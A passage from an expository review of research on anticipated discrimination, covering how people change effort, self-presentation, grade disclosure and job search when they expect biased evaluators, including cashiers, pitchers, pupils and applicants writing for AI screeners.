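The clearest reason the results conflict is that the experiments differ in whether effort could influence the evaluator. Firms in the Irvine game hired without seeing who had invested, so a purple worker who expected rejection could not improve their chances by investing and could only save the cost. In Korlyakova's task the third party might see the score, and in Duell and Landa's the supervisor always saw the result. Only these two designs left room for compensating effort, and both experiments found signs of it, consistent with the earlier models.

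The experiments also differ in where participants' expectations came from. Purple workers in the Irvine game had seen firms reject them. Korlyakova's participants drew on a lifetime of experience, and a line of text with a bar chart closed less than half the gap between their beliefs and the actual figure. Duell and Landa's workers had belonged to their group for less than an hour. An expectation based on repeated rejection may well affect effort more than one based on a survey figure, but none of these studies compares the two directly.

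Participants in these experiments also could not apply to another firm or leave the market. They could only work less or disguise themselves. In models with several colleges, expected bias has some of its largest effects by leading candidates to apply elsewhere or leave. The Irvine game also had no fixed number of jobs. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2017), whom Dianat and colleagues cite, found that discrimination arises more easily and more strongly in the laboratory when workers compete for the same job, so a game with one worker per firm may understate discrimination in an admissions contest.

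### Small stakes, artificial groups and short tasks

The stakes in these experiments are low, which could distort behavior in either direction. Participants in the Irvine game were paid for only one of 40 or 50 rounds, so investing in any single round raised the expected earnings of a worker who got the job by about five cents. Korlyakova's participants competed over $2. Anderson, Fryer and Holt (2005), in *Discrimination*, describe two bargaining experiments in which some students received gold stars. Students offered more to people with stars when sharing out chocolates, but not when sharing out $10. Yet in a trading experiment with real money, people with stars earned more than others, even when everybody knew that the stars had been handed out at random. These results don't support a general rule about whether money removes arbitrary favoritism.

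For effort, the more serious problem is that the response may not be proportional to the stakes. In the contest models, candidates adjust smoothly when a place is worth little and drop out suddenly when it is worth a lot. A 2 percent change in the number of problems attempted for a share of $2 is therefore equally compatible with a much larger change and with no change when a university place is at stake.

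Short tasks have a similar limit. Korlyakova's participants attempted nearly 18 of 20 problems in five minutes, so they could attempt few more, though they had more room to improve their accuracy. Most people will work for five minutes out of interest or pride, whatever they expect to earn. A student who studies for a year, by contrast, gives up evenings and wages, and gains skills. In the Irvine game, participants invested by pressing a button and paying a price, so the game measures how people respond to incentives but not whether they can keep up effort they think will go unrewarded. A field experiment in which students prepared for a mathematics contest comes closer to real study, although it varied the rules of the competition rather than bias in the scoring.

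Groups based on colors or painters have no prior history, so any difference between them must come from the game. The Irvine result is therefore good evidence that a past handicap alone can keep people from investing, even without prejudice. It doesn't show how common this is, because the researchers chose the size of the handicap and made the record public. Korlyakova's study involved real racial groups and real beliefs, but only one kind of discrimination, an open choice to give a white stranger more money. Korlyakova notes that people who would avoid discriminating so openly may do it where they can find an excuse. Participants who guessed 36 out of 100 were wrong about that survey, but not necessarily about the employers they deal with.

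Research on real job applicants would remove some of these doubts. In *Anticipated Discrimination and Wage Negotiation*, Charness, Cobo-Reyes and colleagues propose a field experiment with people who apply for an advertised job through an online portal. The baseline group fills in a standard CV with name, age, education and employment, while another group fills in a gender-blind version. The researchers then compare the wages the two groups ask for. The wage requests measure how much people think they can demand, which may change with expected bias even if their effort does not.

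## Experiments on concealing identity and adjusting self-presentation

Job applicants usually have some control over what evaluators learn about their group, unlike the workers in most of the experiments on effort. They choose which first name to put on a résumé and which clubs, awards and interests to list. An applicant who expects bias can use these choices to hide her identity, but she has to guess which evaluators are biased, and she may dislike the pretence.

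### Résumé whitening

Kang, DeCelles and colleagues (2016), in *Whitened Résumés*, studied job seekers who conceal or play down racial cues in their applications, a practice known as *résumé whitening*. They first interviewed 59 Black and Asian university students. Thirty-one percent of the Black students and 40 percent of the Asian students said they had whitened their résumés. Some replaced a Chinese first name with an English one, such as Luke for Lei. One student left out a prestigious scholarship because it would have revealed the student's race. Some interviewees considered whitening essential, while others refused to do it.

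In a laboratory study, minority students prepared résumés for different job postings. When the employer presented itself as valuing diversity, the students whitened their résumés less, leaving in more signs of their race. They apparently took the employer's claim as evidence that they faced a smaller penalty.

To test whether employers' diversity statements reflect how they treat applicants, Kang and colleagues sent invented résumés to 1,600 entry-level job postings in 16 American metropolitan areas and counted the callbacks. Employers responded to 25.5 percent of Black applicants' résumés when both the name and the experience were white-sounding, and to 10 percent when the racial cues stayed in. For Asian applicants, the figures were 21 and 11.5 percent. Employers whose postings included a diversity statement discriminated against résumés with racial cues as much as the others did.

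An employer's diversity statement can hurt applicants who believe it. Suppose a Black applicant whitens her résumé for ordinary employers but not for those that advertise their commitment to diversity. If the average rates apply to both, she has a 25.5 percent chance of a callback from an ordinary employer and a 10 percent chance from one that advertises its commitment to diversity. She stops whitening her résumé because she expects less bias, even though the actual bias is the same.

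The trap could also affect employers' callback records. Suppose, using invented shares, that 40 percent of Black applicants whiten their résumés for employers without a diversity statement and 20 percent do so for employers with one. At the callback rates above, employers without a statement would call back 16.2 percent of their Black applicants, and employers with one would call back only 13.1 percent. An observer might conclude that the statements hid worse discrimination, even though both kinds of employer treat identical résumés alike.

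Because employers chose whether to post a statement, the audit cannot show whether adopting one changes how a firm hires. This hardly matters to an applicant, who wants to know whether employers that post such statements treat people like her better, and on this evidence they do not. She is also unlikely to find this out from experience, because employers seldom explain rejections and she never sees how the other version of her résumé would have fared.

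A biased employer can still reject an applicant at the interview, so whitening her résumé may raise her chance of a job offer by less than it raises her chance of a callback. If she leaves the racial cues in and gets a callback, she also learns that the employer has at least not rejected her for them, which she could not learn with a whitened résumé.

### Claiming another ethnicity

Some people go further and claim an identity that isn't theirs. *Do Minorities Misrepresent Their Ethnicity to Avoid Discrimination?* (Kudashvili and Lergetporer, 2019) studies this in the country of Georgia, where names reliably identify ethnicity. Many ethnic Armenians have reportedly taken Georgian names to escape discrimination, and a legal name change costs about $20.

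The experiment was a *trust game* with 758 pupils aged 12 to 17 at six schools in Tbilisi. The two economists published it in 2022 under a different title. One pupil, the sender, got ten tokens and could pass any number of them to a receiver at another school. The researchers tripled whatever the sender passed on, and the receiver decided how much to give back. The sender is a little like an employer who invests in a recruit before knowing what the recruit will contribute. To reveal the receiver's ethnicity without identifying the receiver, the researchers showed the sender ten first names and said the receiver's was among them.

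Georgian senders sent an average of 5.2 tokens to Georgian receivers and 4.0 to Armenian ones. They expected Armenians to return about 0.8 tokens less for the same transfer, and Armenians did return just over 0.5 tokens less. At least part of the gap was therefore statistical discrimination based on roughly accurate beliefs.

In another version of the game, Armenian receivers could first send a message truthfully saying that their name was on a list of Armenian names, send one falsely saying that it was on a list of Georgian names, or send nothing. When the sender was Georgian, 43 percent falsely claimed a Georgian name, but none did when the sender was Armenian, so those who lied were responding to the sender's ethnicity rather than a general wish to pass as Georgian.

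In Kudashvili and Lergetporer's experiment, more than half of the Armenian receivers chose not to lie about their ethnicity, though lying could have earned them more money. An extra 1.2 tokens from the sender becomes 3.6 after tripling, worth about $2.90 before the receiver returns anything. The study found that the choice depended on how much receivers expected to gain and how attached they were to their ethnic group.

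The chance to send a message halved the average gap in what Georgians passed on. In their summary, Kudashvili and Lergetporer write that misrepresentation eliminated the discrimination. Both statements can be true if Georgians treated everyone who claimed a Georgian name as Georgian. The 43 percent of Armenian receivers who claimed one would then avoid the penalty, which would close a little under half of the average gap. Because the researchers tripled every token, the larger transfers also left each pair with more to share.

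The lie worked partly because senders had little reason to doubt it. The researchers told them that the message came from the other pupil but not which messages the pupil could choose from. A sender who knew that any Armenian could claim a Georgian name for free would learn little from the claim, and might also trust real Georgians less. Senders could also learn to distrust the message over time, because those who believed it expected higher returns than Armenian pupils gave on average.

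Kudashvili and Lergetporer also collect evidence that people conceal their identity outside the laboratory. Among Arab car dealers in Israel, 30 percent hid their names in advertisements. In Sweden, immigrants from Asian, African and Slavic countries earned substantially more after they took Swedish-sounding surnames, although people who change their names may also make other efforts to get ahead.

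### Hiding when evaluators do not discriminate on average

The Armenian pupils concealed their identity to avoid a real penalty, but the women in Charness and colleagues' avatar experiment seem to have done so to avoid one that did not exist. *Sexual Identity, Gender, and Anticipated Discrimination in Prosocial Behavior* (Aksoy, Chadd and Koh, 2023) reports a similar result when people could signal support for LGBTQ+ people.

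Their online experiment had 282 American recipients, with roughly equal numbers of heterosexual women, lesbian women, heterosexual men and gay men. Each recipient chose an ID with a string of characters and one of three flags, including the rainbow Pride flag. A decision-maker later saw the ID and divided $5 between themselves and the recipient. A random half of the recipients knew when they chose their ID that the decision-maker would see it. The other half learned about the decision-maker only after choosing.

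Among recipients who did not know, 63.7 percent chose the Pride flag, compared with 57.4 percent of those who did. This difference of 6.3 percentage points could easily be chance (p = 0.329; confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 5.1). But the average combines differences that go in opposite directions for women and men.

| Recipients | Chose the Pride flag, not knowing its use | Chose it, knowing its use |
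|---|---|---|
| Heterosexual women | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Lesbian women | 89.5% | 62.5% |
| Heterosexual men | 34.3% | 48.6% |
| Gay men | 73.0% | 87.9% |

The fall was statistically significant in both groups of women, though among heterosexual women it was no longer significant once Aksoy and colleagues controlled for many attitudes and beliefs. The rise among men was not significant in either group. Each figure in the table comes from only about 35 people, so the sizes of the changes are uncertain. The evidence for a difference between the sexes is stronger, and Aksoy and colleagues had planned in advance to look for it.

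The reason for the difference is less clear. Women who knew how the ID would be used expected recipients with the Pride flag to get less money, while men expected them to get slightly more. But people's stated beliefs did not help predict their own choices, and only 8.8 percent of the informed women mentioned a strategic reason when asked to explain their flag. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that women who have faced gender discrimination are quicker to expect discrimination on other grounds. In a national survey they examined, people who reported more gender discrimination also thought discrimination against gay and lesbian people was more severe. This is a correlation, and they added the analysis after seeing the results.

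The 590 decision-makers gave 38.9 percent of the money to recipients without the Pride flag and 37.0 percent to those with it. The difference of about ten cents could be due to chance, though the confidence interval includes a penalty of up to about 4.6 percentage points, or 23 cents, for showing the flag. On average, the women who hid their support gained little or nothing.

That average may conceal some discrimination. Decision-makers who described themselves as conservative on social issues gave about 14 points (70 cents) less to recipients they believed were not heterosexual. Aksoy and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the decision-makers formed these beliefs themselves, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of flags. But it suggests that a recipient who knew her decision-maker was conservative could earn more by hiding her identity. Recipients in this experiment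 knew nothing about their decision-makers.

### Choosing which trait to show

Lane (2023), in *The strategic use of social identity*, studied how well people choose which side of themselves to present. Lane gave receivers the kind of knowledge an applicant gets from reading about an employer.

The experiment took place online in June 2022 with students at the University of Nottingham. Everyone first stated their gender, ethnicity, university faculty, preference between two paintings and opinion on Brexit. Each receiver then saw all five traits of a sender and chose one of their own to reveal, without being able to lie about it. Participants played two games, with a new partner for the second. In one, the sender divided £14 with the receiver. In the other, a trust game, the sender could pass on up to £5, which Lane tripled.

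Senders decided in advance how much to give for each trait they might see, 17 amounts in all, so Lane could calculate what each receiver would have got by revealing a different trait. Senders did not know that receivers had chosen which trait to reveal, so they had no reason to infer anything from what was left out. This prevented the unraveling that can make concealment fail.

Senders generally favored people like themselves, most strongly over politics. Opponents of Brexit gave about twice as much to fellow opponents as to supporters. Receivers correctly expected politics to matter most, but on every trait in both games they predicted more than twice as much favoritism as senders showed. For example, they expected white senders to favor white receivers, but white senders gave them slightly less than they gave others. They also expected men to give less to people who were neither male nor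 female, but men gave them only slightly less.

The table shows the average amount the sender gave, before any tripling, depending on how the receiver's trait was chosen.

| Trait revealed | Dividing £14 | Trust game, up to £5 |
|---|---|---|
| The one that paid worst | £2.58 | £1.33 |
| One picked at random | £3.31 | £1.71 |
| The one the receiver predicted would pay best | £3.33 | £1.76 |
| The one the receiver chose | £3.57 | £1.80 |
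| The one that paid best | £4.03 | £2.08 |

Receivers' choices earned them 7.9 percent more than chance in the first game and 5.3 percent more in the trust game. Perfect choices would have earned them about 22 percent more in each, so they captured 36 and 24 percent of the possible gain. (Lane's 2024 journal article on the experiment gives potential gains of up to about 56 percent, which matches the distance between the worst and the best trait when dividing £14.)

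The shortfall arose partly from mistaken predictions and partly because many receivers did not try to earn as much as they could. Only 50 percent in the first game and 54 percent in the trust game revealed a trait that they expected to pay at least as well as any other. Some of the rest may have misunderstood the task, but even among receivers who answered every comprehension question correctly, the figures were only 63 and 65 percent. Lane concludes that people get some satisfaction from showing the sides of themselves they care about. Receivers revealed their politics or faculty more often, and their gender or ethnicity less often, than their payoff predictions would explain.

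Receivers who preferred to reveal their politics, against their own predictions, often did better as a result, because politics was the best choice on average. If they had all followed their predictions, they would have earned barely more than chance from the division of £14. Lane regards this benefit as luck and sees no reason to expect it elsewhere.

Receivers who shared more traits with a sender tended to predict the sender's favoritism more accurately, although the link was statistically clear for only some traits. If the same is true in hiring, the applicants who differ most from their evaluators are both the most likely to be hurt by favoritism and the least able to judge how much of it there is. Lane did not pay receivers for accurate predictions, so some of the error may be due to carelessness, but Korlyakova's participants made the same kind of mistake.

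An applicant's choice is harder than a receiver's in one respect, because Lane's senders saw a single trait, while an employer reading a résumé sees many and can guess others. A student who mentions a campaign group to appeal to a like-minded recruiter may also reveal her ethnicity or religion.

### Writing for an AI evaluator

Candidates also present themselves differently when they expect AI to assess them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) compared people who expected an AI assessor with people who expected a human one. In 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants, those who expected AI emphasized their analytical qualities and played down intuition and emotion. They did so because they believed that AI gives more weight to analysis, and the shift shrank when the researchers changed this belief.

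Any candidate may respond this way, even one who expects no bias against a group. The response can still distort selection much as whitening does, because an evaluator sees candidates' beliefs about the evaluation mixed with their actual traits. If an applicant for a counselling job plays down her warmth because she has guessed wrongly what the software rewards, she may hide the quality the employer wants most.

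AI screeners can score an application higher or lower depending on which AI model wrote it. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 language models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. When they saw only the letters, they rated those by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.45 points above average and those by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that applicants can run free on a laptop, 0.53 points below. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the largest average advantage shrank to 0.12 points. Several models also favored their own letters. In the worst combination of models, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of the choice of writing tool.

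Pagan and colleagues' results give an idea of how much an applicant could gain by guessing the screener's taste, though the study did not examine how applicants react. The gain is modest compared with the effect of the candidate's record, since screeners scored stronger candidates' CVs 2.25 points higher on average than weaker candidates' CVs. It is also unreliable. Letters by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 0.44 points above average when screeners saw only the letter but 0.05 points below when they also saw the CV, so an applicant who chose that model for its reputation could end up slightly worse off.

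Applicants can change their writing tool in minutes, unlike their ethnicity or gender. If they knew which models the screeners preferred, most could switch, and the advantage would fade as more letters came from the same few models. The penalty would then fall mainly on applicants who had not heard about the preference or could not pay for a preferred model.

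## Evidence from workplaces, schools and transcripts

Cashiers, pitchers and pupils have more at stake than participants in an experiment, but researchers seldom know what they expect from the people who judge them. If members of a minority work less under a biased manager, they may be responding to perceived bias, expecting the manager not to reward their effort. They may also be reacting to how the manager actually treats them, or they may differ from their colleagues in ways that have nothing to do with the manager. Some researchers try to separate these explanations by comparing the same person under different evaluators, others by asking people what they expect.

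### Managers' and teachers' stereotypes

*Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) followed 204 new cashiers on six-month contracts in 34 stores of a French supermarket chain. A computer program set their shifts, so the cashiers could not choose whom they worked with, and each worked under different managers on different days. French law forbids asking workers about their ethnicity, so a specialist organization classified the cashiers' names, and 28 percent had North African or sub-Saharan African names.

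The managers took an implicit association test, sorting French and North African names and words such as "reliable" and "incompetent" as fast as they could. Managers who sorted faster when North African names shared a side of the screen with negative words got higher bias scores. Two thirds showed moderate to severe bias. The score measures a mental association, so it does not estimate β.

The table shows how minority cashiers' work changed when the manager's score was one standard deviation higher, relative to the change among other cashiers.

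| Measure | Average for all cashiers | Change for minority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of shifts missed | 1.6% | 1.0 point higher |
| Minutes worked beyond the schedule | −0.1 | 3.3 fewer |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | 0.28 fewer |
| Seconds between customers | 28.7 | 1.2 more |

With absences included, minority cashiers worked about eight fewer minutes a day for each standard deviation of manager bias. The average manager scored 1.35 standard deviations above neutral, so cashiers under that manager would lose about 11 minutes of a 7.2-hour shift, or 2.5 percent of their pay, compared with those under a neutral one. The true effects may be larger, because people who take the bias test twice often get quite different scores. Glover and colleagues estimate that this noise shrinks the measured effects by a factor of about 1.8.

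Over all shifts, minority cashiers served about 2 percent more customers than their colleagues, a difference that could be due to chance. On the few days when they worked mainly with unbiased managers, they served 9 percent more. Glover and colleagues think that the chain in effect sets a higher hiring standard for minority applicants, because its managers' bias makes them less productive than equally qualified colleagues. The two effects cancel out in the averages, which therefore look as if the chain hired both groups to the same standard and managed them equally well. Coate and Loury's model leaves out this kind of self-confirming belief, in which the employer's own managers lower the output of workers whose skills have not changed.

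Glover and colleagues conclude that biased managers interacted less with minority cashiers, rather than being openly hostile to them. In a later telephone survey, which half of the cashiers answered, minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse registers or breaks. Biased managers were even less likely to send them to clean, the least popular task. Minority cashiers were 1.5 percentage points less likely to remember a manager who was one standard deviation more biased, and cashiers in general scanned about 1.5 more items per minute under managers they remembered.

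Together, those two figures explain little of the slowdown. Multiplying the drop of 1.5 percentage points by 1.5 items gives about 0.02 items per minute, less than a tenth of the total effect. Remembering a manager months later is a crude measure of contact, so contact may well matter more than this estimate suggests, but the survey does not show that it does.

Because the program assigned the shifts, differences between cashiers cannot explain the results. It is harder to separate perceived bias from actual treatment, since nobody asked the cashiers whether they thought their managers were biased. The absences are the best sign that cashiers responded to bias they expected. The stores posted schedules weeks ahead, so a cashier who stayed home did so before the manager had done anything that day. The shorter hours are more ambiguous. Minority cashiers did not leave early more often, but they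 stayed late less often, possibly because managers did not ask them to. These cashiers also scanned slightly more slowly for the rest of the week after a day with a biased manager, so they were not just saving their effort for better days.

Carlana (2019), in *Implicit Stereotypes*, gave a similar test to mathematics teachers in Italian middle schools. When the teacher associated science more strongly with men, girls fell further behind boys in standardized mathematics tests. They also went on to less demanding high schools, following their teachers' recommendations. Lower confidence in their mathematical ability explains part of the effect. Standardized tests leave a teacher little room to mark girls down, so the girls probably didn't do worse because they expected biased scoring. In the contest models, a girl who comes to doubt her ability acts as if her cost of effort were higher, whatever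 she believes about β. Carlana's evidence therefore concerns how actual treatment affects self-belief.

### Pitchers who leave the umpire less to decide

A baseball pitcher knows before he throws which home-plate umpire will judge his pitches. When the batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike, which helps the pitcher, or a ball, which helps the batter. Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2011) found in *Strike Three* that umpires called fewer strikes for pitchers of a different race or ethnicity than their own, mainly where nobody was checking the umpires closely.

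The university's account of the research, *White favoritism by Major League umps lowers minority pitcher performance, pay* (Allen, 2011), describes data on 3.5 million pitches from 2004 to 2008, when about 89 percent of umpires and 70 percent of pitchers were white. About a third of the ballparks had cameras that checked the umpires' calls. In parks without cameras, a minority pitcher's chance of a called strike was 0.63 percent higher with an umpire of his own race, and the favoritism was limited to pitches that could not end the batter's turn. In parks with cameras, his chance was 1.03 percent lower with an umpire of his own race. Cameras should have removed the favoritism without reversing it, so the reversal may be chance, or umpires may have overcorrected.

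In parks without cameras, the pitchers threw more often when the umpire was of their own race to the edges of the strike zone, where the umpire has the most discretion. When they expected bias, they threw more fastballs over the middle of the plate. An umpire can hardly call such a pitch a ball, but batters find it easier to hit.

A small bias can change a pitcher's choice and then be undetectable in the umpire's calls, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a called strike is worth 1 to the pitcher and a called ball −1, and an unbiased umpire calls 55 percent of his edge pitches strikes. An edge pitch is then worth 0.10 on average, while a pitch over the middle is worth 0.05 with either umpire. If a biased umpire calls only 52 percent of the edge pitches strikes, they are worth 0.04, so the pitcher switches to the middle. The average value of his pitches has halved, but an auditor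 who looks for unfair calls will find none, because he no longer throws the pitches that the umpire would have judged unfairly, and his poorer record will look like a lack of skill.

Parsons and colleagues likewise found that the direct effect on calls was small, and that the indirect effect through pitchers' tactics may be larger. They estimated that the bias lowered minority pitchers' pay by $50,000 to $400,000 a year, or roughly 1 to 8 percent of the $4.8 million that the average starting pitcher earned at the time.

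This design comes closer than the supermarket study to isolating perceived bias, because the analysis allowed for differences between individual pitchers and the pitcher chooses his pitch before the umpire makes the call. The results of the pitches are harder to interpret because batters adapt too. A batter who expects the umpire to favor the pitcher has to swing at worse pitches.

Researchers disagree about whether the umpires were biased. *Is There Racial Bias Among Umpires?*, a review for the Society for American Baseball Research, found the 2007 version of the paper unconvincing. Baseball Prospectus' *Caught Looking* discusses two later papers that re-examined the finding with data going back to 1997 and 1989. If the umpires were fair, any change in pitchers' tactics would be a response to perceived bias alone, but it would still give batters easier pitches.

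### Pupils who expect employers to discriminate

Unlike supermarket records and pitch data, a survey of young people in England measured expectations directly. At age 14 or 15, pupils said whether they thought their skin color, ethnic origin or religion would make it harder for them to get a job. Dickerson and colleagues linked the answers of 3,483 ethnic-minority pupils to their results in the GCSEs, the national exams that pupils take at 15 or 16. Sixteen percent had answered yes and 22 percent "don't know". The researchers combined these two groups, reasoning that both had at least considered the possibility of discrimination.

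These pupils scored about a quarter of a grade higher in English, mathematics and science than pupils of the same ethnic background in the same region who had answered no. They were also 8 percentage points more likely to get at least five good grades including English and mathematics, a standard that 45 percent of the others reached. The lead remained when Dickerson and colleagues compared pupils at the same school, and when they controlled for family background, self-rated ability and experiences of bullying or of discrimination by teachers.

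There are also signs of extra effort. Among pupils surveyed during term time, those who expected discrimination were 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to do homework every weekday evening, an increase of a quarter to a third. They also took slightly more GCSEs and were less likely to take a vocational alternative. Lang and Manove inferred a similar response from the extra schooling of Black Americans, but they had no data on people's expectations.

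External examiners mark most GCSE papers without knowing the pupil's identity, which largely rules out biased scoring as the explanation. The main concern is that pupils who think more about how the world works may both notice discrimination and do well in exams. Dickerson and colleagues calculated that, even on a conservative assumption, such unmeasured traits could explain the result only if they were roughly three to six times as strongly related to expecting discrimination as all the traits the study controlled for.

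At 16, pupils who expected discrimination were about 0.15 standard deviations ahead, but the lead shrinks when pupils with the same earlier test scores are compared. Among pupils with the same scores at 11, it was about 0.07. Among pupils with the same scores at 14, it was 0.06 in English, 0.03 in mathematics and 0.01 in science, and only the English figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. Dickerson and colleagues argue that the pupils probably expected discrimination well before 14 and that this had already raised their earlier scores. Adjusting for that gives leads of 0.18 in English, 0.14 in mathematics and 0.04 in science, of which only the English figure is clearly above zero. But the same numbers would appear if these pupils had been ahead all along for other reasons. The survey first asked about discrimination after the age-14 tests, so it cannot show which explanation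 is right.

The "don't know" answers raise a further doubt. In mathematics, pupils who weren't sure whether they would face discrimination led the rest by 0.30 grades, and those who definitely expected it led by 0.28. Dickerson and colleagues say this supports combining the two groups. But if the expectation itself drove the effort, pupils who were sure of it might be expected to respond more. Both answers may partly reflect how thoughtful the pupils are.

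Any extra effort also seems to have come before the exams. Dickerson and colleagues cite earlier research that used the same survey question and found that, among pupils with the same GCSE results, expecting discrimination made no difference to whether they took academic courses, took vocational courses or left education.

### Grades that students could hide

During the pandemic, a large public university in the American Midwest let students replace a letter grade, after seeing it, with a "Pass" that did not count toward their grade point average (GPA). Lepage, Li and Zafar (2022), in *Anticipated Gender Discrimination and Grade Disclosure*, found that 33 percent of men and 23 percent of women hid at least one grade this way in a given term. Women's odds of hiding a particular grade were about 69 percent of men's, even when they had similar grades, averages, courses and majors. About 97 percent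 of the hidden grades would have lowered the student's GPA, so women more often passed up an easy way to raise their GPAs.

Lepage and colleagues explain this with a model in which an employer combines two pieces of evidence:

estimated productivity = w × GPA + (1 − w) × impression from an interview.

Hiding a grade raises the GPA, and some employers take the new figure at face value. The others notice the hidden grade and estimate the true GPA correctly on average, but they trust the estimate less and so put more weight on the interview.

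In an invented example, hiding a grade raises a student's GPA from 3.4 to 3.6. Half of employers don't notice and give GPA a weight, w, of 0.6, with the rest on the interview. The other half notice, infer the original 3.4 and lower w to 0.4. For a man whose interview also suggests 3.4, employers' average estimate is 3.46 if he hides the grade and 3.40 if he doesn't. Lepage and colleagues describe three ways expected bias could make a woman decide differently.

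- Employers may underrate women in interviews. Hiding a grade shifts weight from the GPA to the interview, so in the example it hurts her if they underrate her by more than 0.6 points.
- Employers who notice a hidden grade may assume that a woman's true GPA is lower than it is. Hiding then hurts her if they underestimate it by more than 0.3 points.
- Employers may check women's transcripts more often. This reduces what she gains from hiding a grade but never turns the gain into a loss.

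Lepage and colleagues surveyed 631 students in 2022. Given equally qualified applicants who had hidden no grades, 68 percent thought an employer would choose the man over the woman. This rose to 85 percent if only the woman had hidden a grade and fell to 26 percent if only the man had. Students also thought that other students, standing in for employers, would underestimate women's average GPA by about 0.06 points. In the example, an interview bias of that size would deter women from hiding a grade only if they would gain less than 0.02 points by doing so, so the expected misjudgment seems too small to explain much by itself, although the hiring answers suggest a much larger expected penalty.

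The survey answers also predicted behavior for some students. Among women in science, technology, engineering, mathematics, business and economics, those near the top of an index of expected discrimination were 30 percent less likely to hide a grade than those near the bottom. The index did not predict grade hiding among men or among women in other fields. Lepage and colleagues estimate that expected discrimination accounts for 22 percent of the gender gap in the first group of fields and 14 percent in the others.

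Those percentages are less certain than they look. Only about a tenth of the students contacted responded, and they answered more than a year after deciding which grades to hide, so some may have been justifying their choices. The sample was also too small to show clearly that the gender gap existed among respondents, which makes estimates of how much each factor contributed to it even more uncertain.

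*The Gender Concealment Gap* (Exley, Fisman and colleagues, 2026) is a larger paper that replaces this one and draws more cautious conclusions about the cause. It covers the same kind of policy at Boston University and a Midwestern flagship university. Students at Boston University hid 52 percent of the grades that would have lowered their GPAs, and students at the flagship hid 33 percent. Women were less likely than men to hide such a grade, by 8.9 percentage points at Boston University and 8.3 points at the flagship.

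At the flagship, the gap was clear in every broad group of majors, and at both universities it appeared among students with high and low GPAs and in courses with different shares of women. Stereotypes about women in technical fields therefore cannot fully explain the gap, and neither can doubt about the grade, because students had already seen it. Exley and colleagues suggest that women may dislike concealment in itself, much as many people dislike lying. They also found in surveys that people expect others to think worse of a woman who hides a grade than of a man who does, which could deter women. The transcripts show that students with similar grades made different choices, and the surveys show perceived bias, but neither source includes data on how employers treated anyone.

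Whatever the cause, the policy raised men's GPAs by about 0.23 points and women's by 0.16, which erased more than half of women's usual lead. An employer who interviews everyone above a fixed GPA would have selected relatively more men than before, though nobody's coursework had changed.

Students can also respond to expected bias through their choice of subject. *Anticipated Discrimination and Major Choice*, which also uses transcripts from a large Midwestern university, reports that fewer women than men choose science, technology, engineering, mathematics, business or economics. Those who do have above-average ability and get higher grades than their ability predicts. The paper explains this with a signalling model in which women expect more discrimination in these fields. That expectation could lead some women to avoid the fields and others to work harder in them, and the avoidance would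 make the women who remain look stronger than women in general. The same pattern could arise if the women who choose these fields are more interested in them, so the grades alone do not show that expected bias is the cause.

### Applying more widely

Pager and Pedulla (2015) tested whether applicants who expect bias avoid certain jobs, using two datasets that recorded which jobs people had applied for. Black job seekers applied to a wider range of occupations than comparable whites, and people who perceived more discrimination searched more broadly. The study found little evidence that Black job seekers avoided or targeted particular kinds of work.

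This makes sense if applicants can't tell which employers are biased, because they can't avoid those employers but can still reduce the risk by applying more widely. Audit evidence that diversity statements are a poor guide to how employers treat résumés suggests that applicants often lack this information.

Pager and Pedulla found a correlation between perceived discrimination and broad job search, but they did not isolate the effect of one on the other. Broad search may itself increase perceived discrimination, because someone who applies for many different jobs collects more rejections and may attribute some of them to discrimination. Differences in contacts or in the local job market could also lead people to search more widely.

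Fair employers can look biased when Black candidates search more broadly than white candidates. Suppose each white applicant sends two applications to jobs in their own field, where everyone has a 10 percent chance of an offer. Each Black applicant does the same and also sends two applications to jobs outside their field, where everyone has a 4 percent chance. Employers make offers on 10 percent of applications from white candidates and 7 percent of those from Black candidates, a representation ratio of 0.7, although they treat equal applications equally. Black applicants have a 25 percent chance of at least one offer, compared with 19 percent for white applicants.

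### Why effort falls in some settings and rises in others

The table compares four of the settings by who sees the effort, when it pays and how easily a biased evaluator can discount it.

| People | Response | Who sees the effort | When it pays | Room to discount it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket cashiers | Less work | The manager on duty, and colleagues through a weekly list of scanning speeds | When the store renews contracts after six months | Large, because managers' opinions count |
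| Baseball pitchers | Safer pitches | The umpire, the batter and sometimes cameras | At once | Small for a pitch over the middle |
| English pupils | Better exam grades | Anonymous examiners, then any employer | Years later | Small, because the grade is on a certificate |
| College women | Fewer hidden grades | Any employer who reads the transcript | At the first job search | Smaller than in an interview |

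Effort rises, or shifts toward hard evidence, where people can get a record that a biased evaluator has trouble reinterpreting. The pupils worried about bias from employers, but employers did not mark their exams. A cashier, however, has to rely partly on the opinion of the manager who gives her less attention. Lundberg and Startz's prediction also differs from Lang and Manove's because the two models make different assumptions about whether employers can see the investment.

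But an objective record is not enough by itself to sustain effort. The supermarkets measured scanning speed exactly and posted it in the break room every week, and minority cashiers still slowed down, probably because one shift hardly affects the record. Scanning 0.28 fewer items per minute on one of four weekly shifts lowers a cashier's posted average by about 0.4 percent, while a manager's attention, or lack of it, lasts all day. Echenique and Li's model predicts that people work harder when evaluators look more closely, and the cashiers seem to have worked less hard when managers paid them less attention.

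The delay before effort is rewarded does not predict whether people respond to expected bias by working more or less. The pupils faced a wait of years and seem to have worked harder, while the cashiers could expect a decision within months and worked less. Delay probably matters more for whether people's beliefs about bias are right. A pitcher hears an umpire's calls throughout the game and can correct a false impression, but most 14-year-olds have never applied for a job, so they may spend years preparing for a penalty without being able to check that it exists.

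The studies of cashiers and pupils also cover different kinds of effort. Glover and colleagues compared one person's work from day to day, while Dickerson and colleagues compared what different people had built up over years. The same person could therefore collect extra qualifications to get past biased employers and then work less under a biased manager. In the supermarkets, 16 percent of the minority cashiers who answered the survey had more than a high school education, compared with 5 percent of the others. That gap could equally reflect the chain's hiring standard or the cashiers' own choices, but either way the better-educated group was the one that slowed down.

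## Changes in admissions rules as tests of incentives

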